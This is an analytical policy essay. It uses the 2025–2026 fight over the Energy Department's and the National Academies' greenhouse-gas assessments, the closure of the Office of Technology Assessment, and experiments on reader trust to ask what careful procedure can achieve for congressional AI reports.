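The White House budget office expected that careful review would make legislators less likely to second-guess scientific findings. Recent congressional AI reports can't be used to test this, because their authors published no outside review. Climate science provides a better test. In 2025 two groups assessed the dangers of greenhouse gases within two months of each other, one in private and the other under the National Academies' rules, and politicians attacked both assessments.

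### Two reports on greenhouse gases

In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which allowed it to limit emissions from cars. On July 29, 2025, it proposed to withdraw this "endangerment finding". For the science, it relied heavily on a new Energy Department report. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked the report's five authors, all sceptical of mainstream climate assessments. They thought warming did less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive climate policies could do more harm than good.

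The five met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Harvey and Waldman's *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* (2025) reported that the department did not name the report's reviewers and asked for public comments only after publishing the draft.

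The Academies announced their own review on August 7 and promised to give the evidence, a level of confidence and any areas of disagreement for each conclusion, according to Lowry (2025), in *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence*. The committee had 16 members and was chaired by Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University. It received more than 200 public comments before drafting, and more than a dozen reviewers read the draft, according to Zhang (2025), in *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. One reviewer had been acting head of the government's ocean and weather agency in President Trump's first term, and one author had consulted for oil and gas companies. On September 17 the committee reported that the 2009 endangerment finding was accurate and that newer evidence had strengthened it.

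Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued the Energy Department under FACA, which governs outside advisers to the executive branch. The department replied that the five authors had only reviewed literature and exchanged facts with an official. Judge William Young wrote that this argument "borders on sophistry", because they had plainly recommended a new approach to climate policy. On January 30, 2026, he ruled that the group had been a federal advisory committee and that the department had broken the law.

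The ruling gave the groups less than they wanted. Young refused to stop the government from using the report or keeping it online, and he dismissed EPA from the case. According to a summary in the Climate Litigation Database, he was satisfied that the department had repaired the harm by disclosing the working group's records. But those records were damaging, and in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026), Zoe Lofgren argued that the emails proved EPA had worked with the authors to create a pretext for a decision it had already made. Her statement is as partisan as anything the Republicans wrote about the Academies, but reporters also found emails in which officials asked the authors to give EPA a scientific record for the repeal.

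### The complaints against the Academies

The Republican chairmen of two House committees objected to the Academies' review three times. James Comer of the Oversight Committee wrote in September 2025, before the report came out. Brian Babin of the Science Committee and two subcommittee chairmen wrote in April 2026, and Comer wrote again in August. The table lists their main complaints and the Academies' answers.

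| Complaint | The Academies' answer | Could procedure have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| No agency asked for the review | The Clean Air Act tells EPA to consider the Academies' input | No |
| Private donors paid for it | Two endowments paid, which kept the study independent | Partly |
| It was too fast | EPA's comment period closed on September 22 | Partly |
| Members had already taken sides | The authors and reviewers came from industry as well as academia | Partly |
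| Members had undisclosed ties | The report disclosed two unavoidable financial conflicts; staff discussions of the others are privileged | Yes |

In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025), Comer argued that the Academies exist to advise the government "at its request". The 1863 charter requires the Academy to investigate a subject whenever a department asks, but it does not obviously ban work that nobody requested, and since 1884 Congress has let the Academy accept private money for research. President George W. Bush's administration requested a climate review in 2001, according to Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science*. In 2025 the administration would have had to request a check on its own proposal to rescind the endangerment finding. A Democratic member of Congress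 would probably have signed a request, but that would have made the study look more partisan.

The House Science Committee (2026) called the funding for the Academy's report "dark money" and speculated that donors who supported the endangerment finding might have influenced the result. The committee had no evidence of this in April, but by August Comer (2026) had some emails about the funding. On July 31, 2025, a week before the announcement, the Academy's president, Marcia McNutt, asked the donor Carol Cicerone to approve the use of an endowment. McNutt wrote that the repeal "would mean the end to federal investment in CO2 reduction" and that EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". Cicerone agreed to fund a report on "the continuing need for CO2 reduction".

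These emails are the best evidence in any of the letters. They show that the head of the institution told a donor what was at stake before the authors looked at any evidence. They don't show that McNutt or Cicerone changed the report, and McNutt's view of the Energy Department's authors was common among climate scientists. The Academies could have published the request for money on the day they announced the study. They could also have let someone who had not expressed an opinion choose the authors.

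The committee finished in 41 days, from August 7 to September 17, though Babin and his colleagues wrote that it took "less than a month". Even 41 days is very short for 16 years of evidence, but the committee could draw on earlier assessments. EPA had set the deadline, and a later report would have missed the decision it was meant to inform. The Academies could have published a narrower report by September and a fuller one the next year, which would have answered the complaint about haste but probably not the others.

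In an internal memo, the Academies had promised to leave out people with strong public positions that might look political. They could have avoided the charge of breaking that promise by publishing a rule they could keep and the reasons for each appointment. McNutt told Harvey and Waldman that the suggestion of bias was "a little ludicrous" when Wright had chosen the other group by himself. She was right that her process was more open. But having former industry advisers on the committee shows only that its members had worked for different employers. They may still have held similar views, since a person can consult for an oil company without doubting the endangerment finding.

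Judith Curry, one of the Energy Department's five authors, made the same point from the other side, noting that the American Meteorological Society's own standards call for authors who reflect "the full range of defensible views". That is a fair criticism of the Academies' committee, which had no evident sceptic, but it applies equally to the department's five sceptics. The Academies could have asked one of the five to review their draft, and published the comments if the others agreed.

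### Errors in the letters, and damage from another report

Some of the complaints were wrong, and no procedure could have prevented them. Comer wrote that the Academies had decided the result in advance because their announcement called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". But his footnote cites the September 17 press release reporting the committee's findings, and the August 7 announcement does not contain the phrase. Comer also claimed in 2025 that FACA required committee members to disclose their conflicts, but FACA excludes the Academies' committees. The House Science Committee complained about that exclusion seven months later.

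Other critics gave the Academies nothing specific to answer. In 2025, Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee urged agencies to find "alternative means for obtaining objective scientific review" and cited "inaccurate references to data" in the Academies' work. They gave no examples, and McNutt did not know which studies they meant. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), which had also attacked the 2001 fuel economy study, objected before there was a report to read. In its comment on the plan, it told the Academies that a fast-track study "undermines the legitimacy of the organizations".

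The critics also pointed to a real failure elsewhere, a lawyer's undisclosed role in the climate chapter of the judges' manual. Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, calculated that more than 40 percent of the chapter's text on extreme weather attribution came from a law review article the lawyer had led. Pielke is a longstanding critic of such work, but anyone can check the overlap by comparing the two texts. Babin and his colleagues argued that the chapter revealed "the same institutional failure" as the greenhouse gas study, although the two had different authors.

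In a post on July 19, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to consider cutting the Academies off from federal money, as Zhang reported. The post was mainly about the manual, but it came days after the Academies' report on extreme weather attribution. The Academies were already short of money. In 2025 their leaders warned staff that about 250 of 1,100 employees might lose their jobs because of federal cuts.

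When the National Academies announced in August that they would review the disputed climate science chapter, they did not say who would do it (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). Three weeks later, Comer predicted "performative whitewashing". He would have had less reason to predict this if the Academies had named an outsider whom both parties trusted.

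The Academies gave Comer nearly 1,500 pages of records but withheld the minutes of closed meetings and the staff's discussions of possible conflicts, citing privilege and the First Amendment. The House Science Committee's *SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation* (2026) rejects similar claims and advises the public to treat the findings with care until the committee has all the documents it requested. An institution that keeps its reasons secret will look as if it is hiding something under investigation, even if it is not.

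### What each report achieved

EPA repealed the endangerment finding on February 12, 2026. It said in a footnote that it would not rely on the Energy Department's report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". It also set aside the Academies' report, saying the repeal was "a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis". EPA now argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that limits on American cars would barely affect the climate. These details come from *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026).

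The Academies' careful assessment did not save the finding, but EPA dropped the Energy Department's careless report from the final rule. Guillén and Chemnick called the assessment the most powerful scientific criticism EPA received. Environmental groups had warned EPA that it could lose in court if it ignored such a report, and EPA appeared to listen. The Academies shouldn't get all the credit, though, because more than 85 scientists had published a 459-page rebuttal of the Energy Department's report, and the lawsuit over the secret meetings was going badly. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

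Because EPA retreated from defending the repeal on scientific grounds, judges will mostly have to decide what the Clean Air Act means rather than compare EPA's evidence with the Academies'. The Academies' report is of little use on that question. EPA's opponents have also found a procedural weakness. In April 2026, 24 state attorneys general and a group of environmental and health organisations asked EPA to reconsider, arguing that the final rule used technical analyses that EPA had carried out after public comment closed, according to Harvard Law School.

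A congressional committee should not expect quite the same legal benefit, because nobody can sue it under FACA for meeting in secret. The quality of its procedure would matter in court mainly if an agency relied on its AI report to justify a rule, because the agency would then have to defend the evidence as its own.

### Why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, even though the agency had an evenly split board, outside review and a good reputation with staff of both parties.

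Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on its own operations. Closing it saved little, but it let the new majority say it had abolished a whole agency. GAO, which was much larger, lost about a quarter of its budget over the next two years and survived. One popular explanation for OTA's closure is that conservatives disliked its findings. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, and calls the closure a blow for "ignorance, bias, and deference to private industry". Moran writes for a project that campaigns against corporate influence, and his account leaves out the budget.

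OTA's slowness also counted against it, and critics could argue that GAO, universities or the National Academies would do the same work.

OTA had few defenders because requests for its studies normally came from committee chairs, and Democrats had chaired every House committee from OTA's founding until January 1995. Ranking Republicans often signed the requests too, but the new Republican chairmen had held their posts for less than a year when Congress defunded OTA. Only 12 of the 535 members of Congress sat on its board at any time. Most of the others had never asked it for anything, so they had little to lose by closing it.

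Suspicion of bias probably made the decision easier. Heritage had published its criticism after the 1984 missile defence paper, and John Gibbons, OTA's director for 14 years, had left in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser. A Republican who already suspected the office would have noticed Gibbons's move, though it does not show that OTA's reports favoured Democrats.

Some Republicans, led by Representative Amo Houghton of New York, tried to keep a smaller version of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The House voted for it, but the final law provided money only to close the office. If bias had been the main reason for closing OTA, the House vote would be hard to explain. More likely, the new majority needed something to cut, and too few members would miss OTA. Its procedures had protected individual reports fairly well and given it a good reputation among the staff who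 read them, but those staff did not vote on its budget.

### Experiments on readers' trust

Researchers have tested several of the relevant practices on readers in medicine, official statistics and pandemic policy, but not with congressional reports. Some of the results are discouraging for a committee that hopes openness will make people believe it.

**Conflicts of interest.** Kesselheim, Robertson, Myers and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American doctors, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or nobody as the funder. The odds that doctors were willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high (an odds ratio of 0.52) when a company had paid for the trial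 as when the institutes had. If half the doctors would have prescribed the drug in the second case, that means about a third in the first:

0.52 ÷ (1 + 0.52) = 0.34

Doctors marked down rigorous company-funded trials as well as weak ones, so disclosure made them more cautious but did not help them tell good research from bad. Readers will probably treat an AI report that discloses its authors' ties the same way, which is a good reason not to choose authors with strong financial ties.

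Disclosing a conflict of interest can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20 if the volunteers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the volunteers had been warned. Valuing a jar of coins is very different from reporting on cyberattacks, and an author who writes under review has less freedom to exaggerate, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

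*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read only a figure, such as one on unemployment or migration, and others read the figure with its uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. This is a good reason to print "55 to 80 percent" beside "likely".

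*Transparent Communication About Negative Features of COVID-19 Vaccines Decreases Acceptance but Increases Trust* (Petersen, Bor, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) describes experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. People who read a frank account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing. A committee may therefore be tempted to hide its doubts to win support for a particular bill, but it has a reason to admit them if it expects to publish more reports.

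**Dissent.** Readers seem to react worse to disagreement among experts than to a margin of error. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed many experiments for *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* and found that numerical ranges usually had a positive effect or none, while disagreement among scientists usually had a negative one. Printing a dissent will therefore probably reduce support for a report somewhat. The summary can limit this loss by giving the authors' estimates as a range, which reads more like a margin of error.

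*Politicians Polarize and Experts Depolarize Public Support for COVID-19 Management Policies Across Countries* (Flores, Cole et al., 2022) surveyed 12,955 people in seven countries, including the United States. Participants liked a policy more when politicians on their own side proposed it than when the other side proposed the identical policy. Proposals from nonpartisan experts or from a coalition of both parties had wider support. The study measured support for policies, not belief in findings, and getting both parties to sign a real report is harder than describing a joint proposal in a survey. But of the practices tested, joint authorship by both parties seems the most likely to reduce dismissal along party lines.

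### What procedure buys

These cases and experiments support the claim that good procedure removes valid objections, which is more modest than the claim the budget office made. With little effort, the Academies could have avoided the complaints about undisclosed ties and weakened those about money and members' views. The chairmen would still have complained about the missing request, the haste and the conclusion, but a neutral reader would have found less in their letters to take seriously.

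A report is also harder to dismiss when officials must give reasons for their decisions. EPA could ignore the Academies' report in a speech, but it had to address the report in a final rule subject to judicial review, where it chose not to contest the science. A court forced the Energy Department to release emails from its report's authors. Congress does not have to give reasons for most of its decisions, so an AI risk report has this protection only when it reaches an agency or a court.

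Careful procedure did less to win allies in the other party. The Academies recruited a former Trump official as a reviewer, but he had no authority to speak for his party, and his involvement made no visible difference to House Republicans. The bipartisan Senate review of the 2017 election assessment fared better because Republican senators had approved the findings and could not dismiss them without disowning their own votes. A committee that wants this protection has to share control of the question, the reviewers and the release with the other party, and accept that the report may be less forceful than its chair would like.

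Procedure also creates records that opponents can use. Comer drew much of his second letter from the Academies' own memo, disclosure forms and emails. Authors should write every such document as if a hostile chairman will read it aloud, and make as few promises in it as possible. Secrecy is no safer, since the Energy Department's group had promised the public nothing and its emails came out anyway.

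No procedure can make Congress act on a report or fund the next one. Congress defunded OTA even though its reputation among readers was largely intact. The successor proposed in H.R. 10946 would be safer from defunding if it regularly answered questions from hundreds of members in both parties, including those who never chair a committee.
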